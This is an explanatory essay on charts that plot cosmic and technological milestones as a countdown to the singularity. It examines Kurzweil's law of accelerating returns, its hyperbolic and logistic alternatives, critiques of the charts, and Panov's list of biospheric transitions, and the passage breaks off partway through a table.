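# Charts that plot cosmic history as a countdown to the singularity

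## How a countdown chart is built and read

A countdown chart graphs the major turning points of history, in many versions from the formation of the galaxy to the computer. Each point stands for one event, and its height gives the number of years that passed before the next. The heights drop steeply, from billions of years between the earliest events to decades between the latest. Several writers have treated this pattern as a law and extended it to a date in the twenty-first century, the singularity, after which change would be too fast for anyone to follow or predict. The best-known examples are titled "Countdown to Singularity" and appear in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045. Other writers have concluded from much the same events that the acceleration is about to end, or that it exists only in the minds of the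 people who listed the events.

### Six milestones and their gaps

Every chart begins with a list of milestones, events its compiler considers major turning points. The physicist Theodore Modis published one in 2002, and Kurzweil reused 27 of its entries as "canonical milestones". Andrey Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) reprints the dates, given as years before 2000. Subtracting each date from the one before it gives the gap, the time to the next event. Six of the 27 entries illustrate the calculation.

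| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Next on the list | Gap in years | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Milky Way | 10 billion | Life on Earth, 4 billion | 6 billion | 60% |
| Cambrian explosion (rapid spread of animal forms) | 430 million | First mammals and dinosaurs, 210 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | *Homo sapiens*, 555,000 | 1,645,000 | 75% |
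| Agriculture | 11,000 | Wheel and writing, 4,907 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | Industrial Revolution, 225 | 314 | 58% |
| Transistor and structure of DNA | 50 | Internet and human genome, 5 | 45 | 90% |

Some of these figures, such as 4,907 and 539, look oddly exact. Korotayev suspects that Modis calculated them some years before 2000 and never adjusted them.

The point for agriculture sits 11,000 years along the horizontal axis and 6,093 years up the vertical one. Ordinary linear axes would make the chart useless, because every human milestone would land in the same corner. If ten billion years took up 20 centimetres, the whole period since the first stone tools would occupy 0.04 millimetres, less than the width of a hair.

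Logarithmic axes avoid this problem. Each step on a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same factor, usually ten, instead of adding the same amount, so the distance from 10 to 100 years equals the distance from one billion to ten billion. A point's position depends on its logarithm, the power to which ten must be raised to give the number. Agriculture sits at 4.04 across and 3.78 up, the Milky Way at 10.00 and 9.78, and the transistor at 1.70 and 1.65. Age falls by 8.3 steps and the gap by 8.1 from the first milestone in the table to the last, so a log-log plot, in which both axes are logarithmic, shows a nearly straight line that drops about one step for every step across.

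That slope means that the gap to the next milestone is always a sizeable share of the milestone's age, as the last column of the table shows. Across the list's 26 gaps, the share ranges from 34 to 90 per cent and averages 54. (The internet, the last entry, has no successor and so no gap.) The share can never exceed 100 per cent, because the next milestone must also lie in the past, so every point on such a chart falls below the diagonal whatever events the compiler picks.

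Logarithmic axes also make large errors look small. A share of 90 per cent is more than two and a half times a share of 34 per cent, yet on an axis nine steps long the two points are less than half a step apart. The axes also cannot show the present, which would lie infinitely far along because the logarithm of zero does not exist. The last fifty years take up as much space as several billion years at the other end.

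Kurzweil's book has versions of the chart with both axes logarithmic and one with only the vertical axis logarithmic. Korotayev, following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, prefers to plot one divided by each gap, which gives a rate in milestones per year. Agriculture's gap of 6,093 years becomes a rate of about 0.00016. The graph of rates is a mirror image of the graph of gaps, rising where Kurzweil's falls, which makes it easier to compare with standard growth curves.

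### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over equal spans of time. Its formula is y = y₀ · 2^(t/d), where y₀ is the starting value, t the time elapsed and d the doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 2 after a decade, 1,024 after a century and about 10³⁰ after a thousand years. It is finite at every date. On a semi-log plot, which has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, exponential growth is a straight line because it rises by the same distance every decade.

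Hyperbolic growth follows y = C/(t* − t), where t is the year, t* is a fixed future date and C is a constant. Korotayev fits this formula to the canonical milestones, with y as the number of milestones per year, and finds t* = 2029 and C close to 2. In 1829, 200 years before t*, the formula gives 2/200, or one milestone a century. In the year 29 it gives 2/2,000, or one every thousand years. It gives one every five years in 2019 and two a year in 2028. In 2029 the denominator is zero.

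Each doubling of the rate uses up half the time that remains, so starting from 1829 the rate doubles by 1929, again by 1979 and again by 2004. Exponential growth has a speed proportional to y, while hyperbolic growth has a speed of y²/C, so when the rate of milestones doubles, the speed at which it grows quadruples. Hyperbolic growth bends upwards on a semi-log plot but is straight on a log-log plot whose horizontal axis measures the time left until t*. A countdown chart measures years before the present instead, but for anything older than a few centuries the 29-year difference is too small to see.

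The gaps in the table fit the hyperbola much better than the exponential curve. The gap shrinks from 6 billion years at the Milky Way to 45 years at the transistor, which takes about 27 halvings. If growth were exponential in calendar time, the gap would halve about every 370 million years and would have been about a century at the Cambrian explosion. The table gives 220 million years. The hyperbola predicts a gap of roughly 5,400 years for agriculture, compared with 6,093 in the table, and 38 years for the transistor, compared with 45. This is why Korotayev objects when Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential.

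Logistic growth begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. One way to write it is y = K/(1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/d)), where K is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and d the initial doubling time. With a ceiling of 100, a midpoint in 2000 and d of ten years, the value is 5.9 in 1960, 11.1 in 1970, 20 in 1980, 50 in 2000, 80 in 2020 and 94 in 2040. An observer in 1970 would have seen the value nearly double every decade and had little reason to expect a ceiling. On a semi-log plot the curve starts out straight and then flattens. A log-log plot does not straighten it either.

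The speed of logistic growth matters more for countdown charts than its level. In the example, the gain per decade is 5.2 in the 1960s, then 8.9, 13.3 and 16.7, after which it falls back through the same values, forming a bell-shaped curve over time. If the rate of milestones follows such a curve, a list compiled near the peak will show gaps between milestones that have shrunk throughout the record, even though they are about to widen.

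### How a list of past events gives a future date

Suppose the gaps between events are 16 years, then 8, 4, 2, 1, and so on, each half the one before. The running total is 16, 24, 28, 30, 31, and so on. It always falls short of 32 by the last gap added, so it gets ever closer to 32 but never passes it. More generally, if the first gap is g and each gap is q times the previous one, with q less than one, the total is g/(1 − q). Infinitely many events therefore fit into a finite stretch of time, and someone who has recorded only those at years 0, 16, 24, 28 and 30 can extrapolate that the series converges on year 32.

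This sum and the hyperbola describe the same pattern. At the start of any gap g in the halving series, the time left before the end is 2g. The rate of events is 1/g, or 2 divided by the time left, which is the hyperbolic formula with C = 2. Korotayev's fitted value of 2.054 corresponds to a series in which each gap is about 51 per cent of the one before. The gaps therefore shrink roughly exponentially from one milestone to the next, while the rate of events over calendar time follows a hyperbola, which has an end date, unlike an exponential curve.

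The factor has to stay constant for the chart to give a date. Gaps of 16, 8, 5⅓, 4 and 3.2 years (16 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on) also keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so they never converge on a date. The date also depends heavily on the size of the factor. If each gap were nine-tenths of the last rather than half, the series that began with 16 years would end after 160 years instead of 32.

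In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a countdown from the history of computing, with each gap about half as long as the one before. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and about two centuries later Charles Babbage conceived the program-controlled computer. About a century after that, between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Konrad Zuse laid the theoretical and practical foundations of computing. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web about half a century later, in 1990. If the pattern holds, the next gap is 25 years, ending in 2015, and all the gaps after 1990 (25, 12.5, 6.25 and so on) add up to 50 years, so the series ends in 2040. Schmidhuber put the end between 2030 and 2040 and called it the Omega point, a term he took from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

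Schmidhuber then extended the scheme over 40,000 years by counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to colonise the world from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture begins 128 lifetimes before, and the Enlightenment and the first steam engines come 4 lifetimes before, around 1720. One lifetime gives 1960, and half a lifetime gives 2000. The dates only have to fit loosely, because he allowed each an error of about 10 per cent, which is some 4,000 years for the spread from Africa. He also assumed the 2040 date from the start in this longer list, so the list is not a second, independent way of arriving at it.

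### Two meanings of singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where the value of a formula becomes infinite or undefined. The hyperbola 2/(2029 − t) has one at t = 2029, but exponential and logistic curves have none. Kurzweil explains the idea correctly in his book, using the example of a constant divided by a number that approaches zero. Korotayev finds it puzzling that Kurzweil did not recognise the same shape in his own countdown charts a few pages away.

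A mathematical singularity is a property of a formula, and no real process can produce infinitely many milestones in a year. A hyperbola that has fitted the past must therefore stop fitting before the date of its singularity, and it cannot be used to predict what happens after it stops fitting. Acceleration might give way to a steady pace, a slowdown or a collapse.

The technological singularity is a predicted period of technical change so fast that nobody beforehand can foresee life after it. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) attributed it to one cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Such minds would speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds even faster. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates on the steady improvement of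 computer hardware, not on a list of historical milestones.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that the comparison with mathematics was loose. A mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing there has to become infinite. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and beyond which prediction is harder. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces the word's present sense to black holes, comparing the arrival of superintelligence to an event horizon that an observer cannot see past. He says every careful version of the idea combines acceleration, a discontinuity and superintelligence. A countdown chart can provide evidence only for the acceleration. Korotayev's formula does not involve machines, and Vinge's event could happen in a century whose milestones were evenly spaced.

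### Where the charts came from

The earliest known use of "singularity" for the course of technology is in one sentence of *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of the mathematician that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

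Later writers have built a good deal on Ulam's account of his conversation with von Neumann. Ulam did not date the conversation or put any words in quotation marks, so it is impossible to tell which of them chose the phrase "essential singularity". In a letter of 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline but expected to have time for changes. Vinge, who quotes the sentence, thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind rather than superhuman minds. The phrase also does not describe a hyperbola, whose singularity is a pole. In mathematics, a function behaves more wildly near an essential singularity than near a pole.

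The American historian Henry Adams tried to write a law of historical acceleration early in the twentieth century, but the popular form of the milestone list owes more to the astronomer Carl Sagan. His Cosmic Calendar of 1977 compresses the history of the universe, which he took to be fifteen billion years, into a single year that begins with the Big Bang. One second then stands for about 475 years. On that scale the first stone tools in Modis's list appear after half past ten on the evening of 31 December, agriculture 23 seconds before midnight, and the printing press in roughly the last second. Eden cites the calendar as a list whose entries show an accelerating trend. Sagan's scale gives equal lengths to equal times, so recent events crowd together at the end of the year. The logarithmic axis of a countdown chart spreads the same events out so that they form a line.

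The roboticist Hans Moravec used a measured curve instead of a list. In *Mind Children* (1988) he extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, back to older kinds of calculating machine and forward to computers with the power of a human brain, which he expected before 2010. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that such hardware was ten to forty years away. Kurzweil combined milestones like Sagan's with hardware curves like Moravec's, and used Vinge's word "singularity" for the point they lead to.

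People read the resulting chart in four ways. Kurzweil sees an exponential law, in which biological and then technical evolution speeds up because each stage builds the tools for the next. According to Korotayev, Panov's list and Modis's both follow a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity in the late 2020s. Modis (2026) instead fits the milestones to the bell-shaped rate of a logistic curve and concludes that change may be close to its peak and about to slow. Schmidhuber raised the fourth reading against his own list, that the acceleration comes from memory, because people and history books give about the same space to each doubling of distance into the past.

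## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the six epochs

Kurzweil's exponential law began as a planning tool. As an inventor in the 1970s, he noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so he began collecting figures on how fast computers, memory and communications were improving in order to design products for the machines of a few years later. Over the next three decades he expanded it into a theory of evolution in general. He published the theory in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), restated it in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and made it the basis of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

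Kurzweil does not claim to foresee particular inventions. In a talk on technology trends, he compared technology as a whole to a gas (Kurzweil, 2006). Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but trillions of trillions of them together follow precise laws. Likewise, single projects succeed or fail unpredictably while the price of computing falls along a smooth curve. The comparison suits prices, which reflect the work of an entire industry, much better than it suits the two dozen or so milestones on a countdown chart, each of which is a single event.

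### The propositions of the law

*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), a short text written when the website Edge asked its contributors to name a law of their own, gives the fullest ordered statement of the law. It begins with positive feedback, in which an evolutionary process uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster than the last. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors and automated factories build them. In biology, DNA kept a protected record of the designs that had worked, and new variations could start from there.

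Kurzweil derives exponential growth from this feedback. Innovators try to improve things by multiples, and the improved tools then produce the next multiple. He argues that "order" and the "returns" of the process both grow this way. He defines order as information that fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or profit for a share-trading program. Order is not the same as complexity, since a theory that unites two older ones may be simpler than either and still fit its purpose better. The returns are the speed, cost-effectiveness or power of the process.

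Anyone can measure returns, for example as calculations per second per dollar, but Kurzweil gives no unit for order, so no number could confirm or refute his claim that order has grown exponentially since the first cells. He anticipates the objection that the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder to increase in a closed system. He replies that evolution takes place in an open system and draws its variety from the disorder around it. He says that even the asteroids that struck the Earth deepened the order of life in the end. On that reading, it is hard to think of a catastrophe that would count against the law.

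The next proposition adds a second level of exponential growth. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of growth itself rises. Computing in the 1940s consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 the industry had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year. According to Kurzweil's figures, price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, doubled every three years at the beginning of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about every year by 2004.

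In the 2001 essay he puts this into a small model, where V is the computing power available per unit of cost and W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = kW, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to spending times V. The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W, with solution W = W₀·exp((k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)), an exponential whose exponent is itself an exponential. Kurzweil instead prints a solution whose exponent grows only with the square of time. The error matters little, because the curve he goes on to fit to real machines is a double exponential. Neither formula reaches infinity at any finite time.

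The model's most important assumption is that V is proportional to W. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effect. If later improvements are harder to find, and V grows only with the square root of W, then knowledge grows with the square of time and computing power rises in a straight line. If V grows with the square of W, the same equation gives a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity at a finite date. Exponential growth is the borderline between these cases, and Kurzweil's argument depends on the feedback staying close to that border, or above it, throughout the forecast period.

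The last group of propositions deals with limits. A paradigm, in Kurzweil's usage, is a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Every paradigm follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, and levels off as the method nears its limits. Investment in possible successors then grows, and one of them takes over. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By around 1960 transistors already had a strong niche market in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five computing paradigms since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected circuits built in three dimensions to be the sixth. Overall growth is then a series of S-curves that together continue exponentially.

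Critics point out that rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially only until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and the variety of its surroundings, both of which he considers relatively unbounded. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

Kurzweil and those who prefer a logistic reading agree that each single technology levels off, but they disagree about whether successive technologies together grow exponentially. S-curves add up to an exponential only if each new ceiling is higher than the last by about the same factor and arrives after about the same interval, and the shape of one S-curve guarantees neither. Kurzweil's evidence is that computing has changed paradigm four times without slowing down, which is a respectable record for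 one industry. The law is also hard to refute, because any slowdown can be explained as the pause before the next paradigm.

### A universe that slowed down

In 1999 Kurzweil presented the law of accelerating returns as one half of a wider Law of Time and Chaos. Under the wider law, the time between salient events, meaning those that change the nature of a process, lengthens as chaos grows and shortens as order grows. Cosmic events can therefore slow down while evolution speeds up. The universe went through its first decisive changes in a fraction of a second and has had long, uneventful stretches since, while life and technology build order, so their salient events come closer together.

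The critic Edward Rothstein, speaking in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this more startling than anything in the book about intelligent machines. In Kurzweil's account, the pace of change depends only on the relation between order and chaos, not on any particular material or invention. Rothstein called the idea extremely suggestive if somebody could formalise it, but he was not convinced that machines would take the path Kurzweil predicted. Formalising the idea would require a way to measure order and chaos, which Kurzweil's definitions do not include.

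The wider law affects where a countdown chart may begin. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that atoms began to form a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang and molecules a few million years after that. Modis's canonical list starts billions of years later, with the Milky Way, so the gaps between these events get longer. On a log-log chart, the formation of atoms would sit more than 13 billion years along the horizontal axis with a gap of only a few million years before the next event, a factor of more than a thousand below the line that the later milestones follow. Kurzweil's own list begins with the origin of life, and the 1999 law gives him a reason to start there, but it gives no reason to start with the Milky Way. The six billion years between the galaxy and life look like the first term of an accelerating series because Modis's list leaves out the faster events that came before.

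### The six epochs

Kurzweil uses the six epochs to describe cosmic history as a history of information. Each epoch has its own carrier of information and uses the previous epoch's information-processing methods to create something new, a process he calls indirection.

| Epoch | What carries information | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules | Carbon compounds intricate enough to copy themselves, and eventually DNA |
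| 2. Biology | DNA | Organisms with senses, nerves and brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns in nerve cells | Abstract thought, which together with the thumb leads to tools |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Biological methods of thought built into technology | A vastly larger intelligence, most of it nonbiological |
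| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy organised for computation | Intelligence throughout the universe |

Carbon is special in the first epoch because it can bond in four directions, while most other elements can bond in only one to three, so it can form complicated three-dimensional molecules. In the third epoch, pattern recognition came first, and Kurzweil says it still accounts for the vast majority of what brains do. To show how much faster the fourth epoch is than the third, he compares brain growth in the most advanced mammals, about one cubic inch every hundred thousand years, with computing capacity, which doubled roughly every year. He grants that neither brain size nor computing capacity alone determines intelligence.

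The first four epochs describe the past, mostly by rearranging textbook science, while the fifth and sixth are forecasts. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity would begin with the fifth epoch and spread from Earth in the sixth. How fast it could spread depends on whether anything can travel faster than light, which he called a highly speculative hope.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil places humanity in the fourth epoch, with some machines already producing results that people cannot fully understand. The fifth, in which humans merge with machines, will begin when a computer passes a valid Turing test, which he expects in 2029. To pass, a machine must converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. This is an odd way to mark the start of the fifth epoch, since a machine could pass the test without merging with anybody. He expects the merger in the 2030s,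 when people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to computers in the cloud. In the sixth epoch, ordinary matter becomes "computronium", matter arranged for the greatest possible density of computation.

Kurzweil uses the six epochs to explain why a trend in computer prices would be related to the Cambrian explosion, and he offers the countdown charts as evidence that both are part of the same pattern. Whether the same process really runs through galaxies, genes and software is a separate question.

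### The countdown charts in the 2005 book

Kurzweil prints four countdown charts. The first uses his own selection of events, from the origin of life to the personal computer and the World Wide Web, with both axes logarithmic. The first gap is the two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and the last is the fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. The second chart plots the same data with a linear time axis. The third puts fifteen lists from different sources on one log-log plot, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Sagan's Cosmic Calendar. The fourth shows the canonical milestones, also on a log-log plot.

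Kurzweil interprets the first chart as showing continual acceleration from biological evolution through technology, with no visible break between them. He uses the third chart, which draws on fifteen compilers, to answer the charge that he chose events to suit his thesis. The compilers disagree about dates and about which events matter, which thickens the line, but the trend is still visible. How strongly this supports his thesis depends on how independently the compilers worked.

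Kurzweil says that order and complexity are the attributes growing exponentially in these charts, but the charts plot neither, since both axes measure time. They show the gaps between events shrinking, and the reader has to infer that something else was growing meanwhile.

The second chart also deserves more attention than Kurzweil gives it, because it is the only one of the four that can test for exponential growth. He presents it as a more dramatic view of the same acceleration and remarks that the details are hard to see. If growth were exponential, the points would form a straight line. Instead, they plunge at the right-hand edge, as they would for a double exponential or a hyperbola, because the intervals between events, like the gaps on Modis's list, shrink too fast towards the present.

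### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

The most quoted number in Kurzweil's argument is his estimate that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The estimate follows from his claim that the rate of progress, which he also calls the paradigm-shift rate, is doubling every decade.

The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per year and doubles every decade, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches at its end gives a total of 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress for the century. The same method gives about 20 years for the twentieth century, the number in the 2005 book, or about a thousandth as much. It also matches his remark that a hundred years of progress at today's rate will take only twenty-five. The first decade contributes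 20 years' worth, the second 40, and half of the third another 40. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the century's total is lower, about 14,800 years, and the hundred years' worth takes thirty. The difference is unimportant for a claim about orders of magnitude.

Kurzweil also says that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. Although the drop from fourteen to seven resembles the halving series that converge on a date, a steady doubling every decade does not produce such a series. Under that doubling, successive blocks of twenty years' worth take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These times keep shrinking, but more and more slowly, and their total has no limit. The 20,000 years of progress therefore do not imply a singular date.

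It is less clear what the number measures. A year of progress is defined only by the time that paradigm shifts take, and Kurzweil measures that time in two different ways. The countdown charts use the gap between one milestone and the next. For the present rate, he cites the time that new inventions take to reach a quarter of the American population, which in the 2006 talk was half a century for the telephone and seven years for the Web. The adoption time therefore halved a little less than three times between 1876, when the telephone appeared, and 1990, or about once every forty years. A halving every decade can only be the most recent rate, and the halving must have been much slower before.

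Kurzweil holds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, and his historical comparisons imply the same. He writes that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it, which requires the rate to have doubled at least about once a century. He adds that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more change than the whole of the nineteenth, which requires a doubling time of about twenty years or less. If one accepts these comparisons, a doubling time of ten years around 2000 is a plausible next step. However, the comparisons are judgements, and Kurzweil does not say how he measured technological change in the year 1000.

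Taken literally, the trend also gives strange results well before 2100. If the Web took seven years to reach a quarter of the population and the time halves every decade, an invention a hundred years later would need two and a half days. Kurzweil agrees that unenhanced humans could not keep up, but answers that nonbiological minds will take over the work. A thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, would experience one calendar year as a millennium and use some of it to make themselves faster still. The forecast for the later part of the century thus depends on machine intelligence arriving on time, so it is not independent evidence that it will.

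### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil derives both of his famous dates from computer prices, not from a countdown chart. He first estimates the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Multiplying that by ten billion brains gives 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second for the human race.

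Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 twentieth-century computers. In his 2001 essay, the curve is 10 raised to the power 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. The exponent is −5 in 1900, or one calculation every 100,000 seconds, and 9.4 in 2000, or about 2.5 billion a second. The curve passes the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049. From 2000 onwards he counts only the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he assumed were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary computing. This choice makes the dates about six years earlier.

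Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing capacity may well be wrong by a large factor, but the best feature of his method is that such an error barely changes the predicted date. When capacity doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by little more than three years, and a hundredfold underestimate delays it by less than seven. The method is much more sensitive to the doubling time, because slower doubling delays every later date, and delays the distant ones most.

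Kurzweil's 2029 date depends on software as well as hardware. In the 2005 book, he expected to get the software mainly by reverse engineering the brain. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He predicted effective models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. The 2001 essay also mentions another route, in which large neural networks learn to understand language and then read all of the world's literature, but he called copying the brain more compelling.

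To arrive at 2045, Kurzweil also considers spending on computing. He projects that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains together. If the world then spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, the machines added in a single year will have a billion times that capacity. Kurzweil considers this increase a profound and disruptive transformation, so he dates the Singularity to 2045.

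An exponential curve has no special point, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold for the Singularity. He chose a billionfold excess of machine over biological intelligence, which gave 2045. In *The Singularity*, a talk for Edge, he said machine intelligence would overtake the biological total around 2030. Treating that crossing as the decisive event would put the Singularity fifteen years earlier on the same data, and requiring a millionfold excess would put it between the two dates. The trend would support a range of dates, and 2045 is precise because Kurzweil picked a round multiple.

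### Kevin Drum's extended line

Soon after Kurzweil's book appeared in 2005, the blogger Kevin Drum criticised its countdown chart in *The Singularity*, a piece for the Washington Monthly. Drum found the hardware and software trends hard to dispute and thought Kurzweil was right about intelligent machines, but he complained that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that revolutionary inventions should by then be about a week apart. That implied the Singularity was imminent, and Drum asked why Kurzweil placed it forty years away.

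His result follows from the slope of the line. On the canonical list, the gap to the next milestone averages 54 per cent of a milestone's age, so an invention that is a month old should have a successor after about two weeks, and one that is a day old after about half a day. Because each gap covers roughly half of the time left before the present, the series converges on the present, and it would do so whenever the compiler lived. Counting the ages back from 2045 instead would make the same list converge on 2045.

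Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that it is not valid to extend a log-log plot, and that a logarithmic axis of past time cannot run into the future anyway. He wrote that a trend may be extended only on a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, and only after the forecaster has checked that the process will not level off. He had done this for computing by analyzing how much computation matter and energy can support. He included the log-log chart "simply to show that a phenomenon has in fact accelerated in the past". For the paradigm-shift rate, he referred Drum to the chart of adoption times.

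Kurzweil is right about the axis, but his reply does not fully answer Drum's objection. Drum extended the line only from about 1975 to 2005, a period that was already past and fits on a logarithmic axis. If the acceleration had held over those thirty years, there should have been increasingly frequent paradigm shifts to put on the chart, but Kurzweil names none in his reply. He could have said that people need time to recognise a milestone, but that would also weaken the right-hand end of every chart of this kind.

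After the reply, the countdown chart plays a smaller part in Kurzweil's argument. It supplies neither date, and it does not justify the exponential formula, because his own rule requires a linear time axis for that, and on such an axis the points bend away from a straight line. The chart is still his main evidence that acceleration is older and broader than the computer industry. He needs that breadth to predict that a new paradigm will take over each time an old one in computing fails. This has happened only four times in a century, but a line running back to the first cells makes those cases look like instances of a general pattern. If the line turned out to come from how people compile lists, he would lose this support. His computing curves would stay the same, but they would be backed only by the history of one industry.

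### The law in its 2024 form

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil repeats his predicted dates of 2029 for the Turing test and about 2045 for the Singularity, and says that the world has kept on schedule. He is firmer than before that "singularity" is only a metaphor, and says that rates of change will not become infinite. He borrowed the term because people at their present level of intelligence cannot comprehend the change it describes.

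Kurzweil's law has become narrower. In 2001 it covered any evolutionary process, and biology was his first example. The introduction to his 2024 book defines it as the tendency of information technologies to become exponentially cheaper, because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. The book still includes the six epochs, in a short opening chapter with no countdown chart. Instead of the earlier book's milestones, it starts with the price-performance of computers from 1939 to 2023, which forms a roughly straight line on a linear time axis. By the standard Kurzweil set out for Drum, this is better evidence than the milestones.

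Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but the exponent has stopped rising, which is slightly awkward for Kurzweil's second level of growth. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the book as it had in 2005. He now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2005. His 2001 formula implied an increase of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times more than happened.

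Kurzweil also writes that the sharply steepening part of the curve arrived in the early 2020s. In 2005 he had said that the world was beginning to reach the "knee", the point where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no inherent knee. The place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the drawing, so a forecaster can find it near the present in any decade.

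The forecast for 2029 is easier to check, and Kurzweil has bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Turing never specified how to run his test, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil describes as much harder than other interpretations. He says a machine able to pass will have to hide some of its abilities, since one that solved every mathematical problem instantly would be recognized as a machine. As of October 2026, he has about three years left to win.

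## The hyperbolic reading of Panov and Korotayev

Kurzweil's milestones bend away from a straight line when plotted on an ordinary time axis, and his exponential law does not explain the bend. Alexander Panov and Andrey Korotayev treat this bend as the main finding. Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, presented his version at a Moscow astronomy seminar in November 2003, two years before *The Singularity Is Near* came out. Fifteen years later Korotayev, who works in big history (the study of the past from the Big Bang to the present as a single story), fitted the same equation to Panov's list and to Modis's.

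### Panov's twenty transitions

Panov originally wanted to know how long chemistry took to produce the first living cell. Nobody can calculate that from first principles, so Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, looked for a pattern in the later history of life that he could extend backwards. He counts human civilisation as part of the biosphere and divides the biosphere's history into phases. He calls the breaks between them "biospheric revolutions" or phase transitions, a term physicists use for abrupt changes such as freezing.

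Panov took the earlier events from palaeontology and the later ones from two scholars who had divided all of human history into periods, the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. He used criteria proposed by the Big History scholar Akop Nazaretyan to decide what counted as a revolution. Panov acknowledges that no exact method exists for selecting the events, that his list is a hypothesis, and that any date could move by up to 30 per cent.

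The English paper stops at 1950, but a Russian version published the same year adds a transition in 1991. Where Panov gave a range of dates, the table uses the midpoint, as Korotayev did. The last column shows the canonical milestone closest in content, with Modis's date in years before 2000.

| No. | Panov's transition | Date | Gap in years | Closest canonical milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion | Origin of life, 4 billion |
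| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 950 million | Complex cells, atmospheric oxygen, 2 billion |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 550 million years ago | 315 million | Cambrian explosion, 430 million |
| 3 | Reptiles dominate the land | 235 million years ago | 169 million | First mammals and dinosaurs, 210 million |
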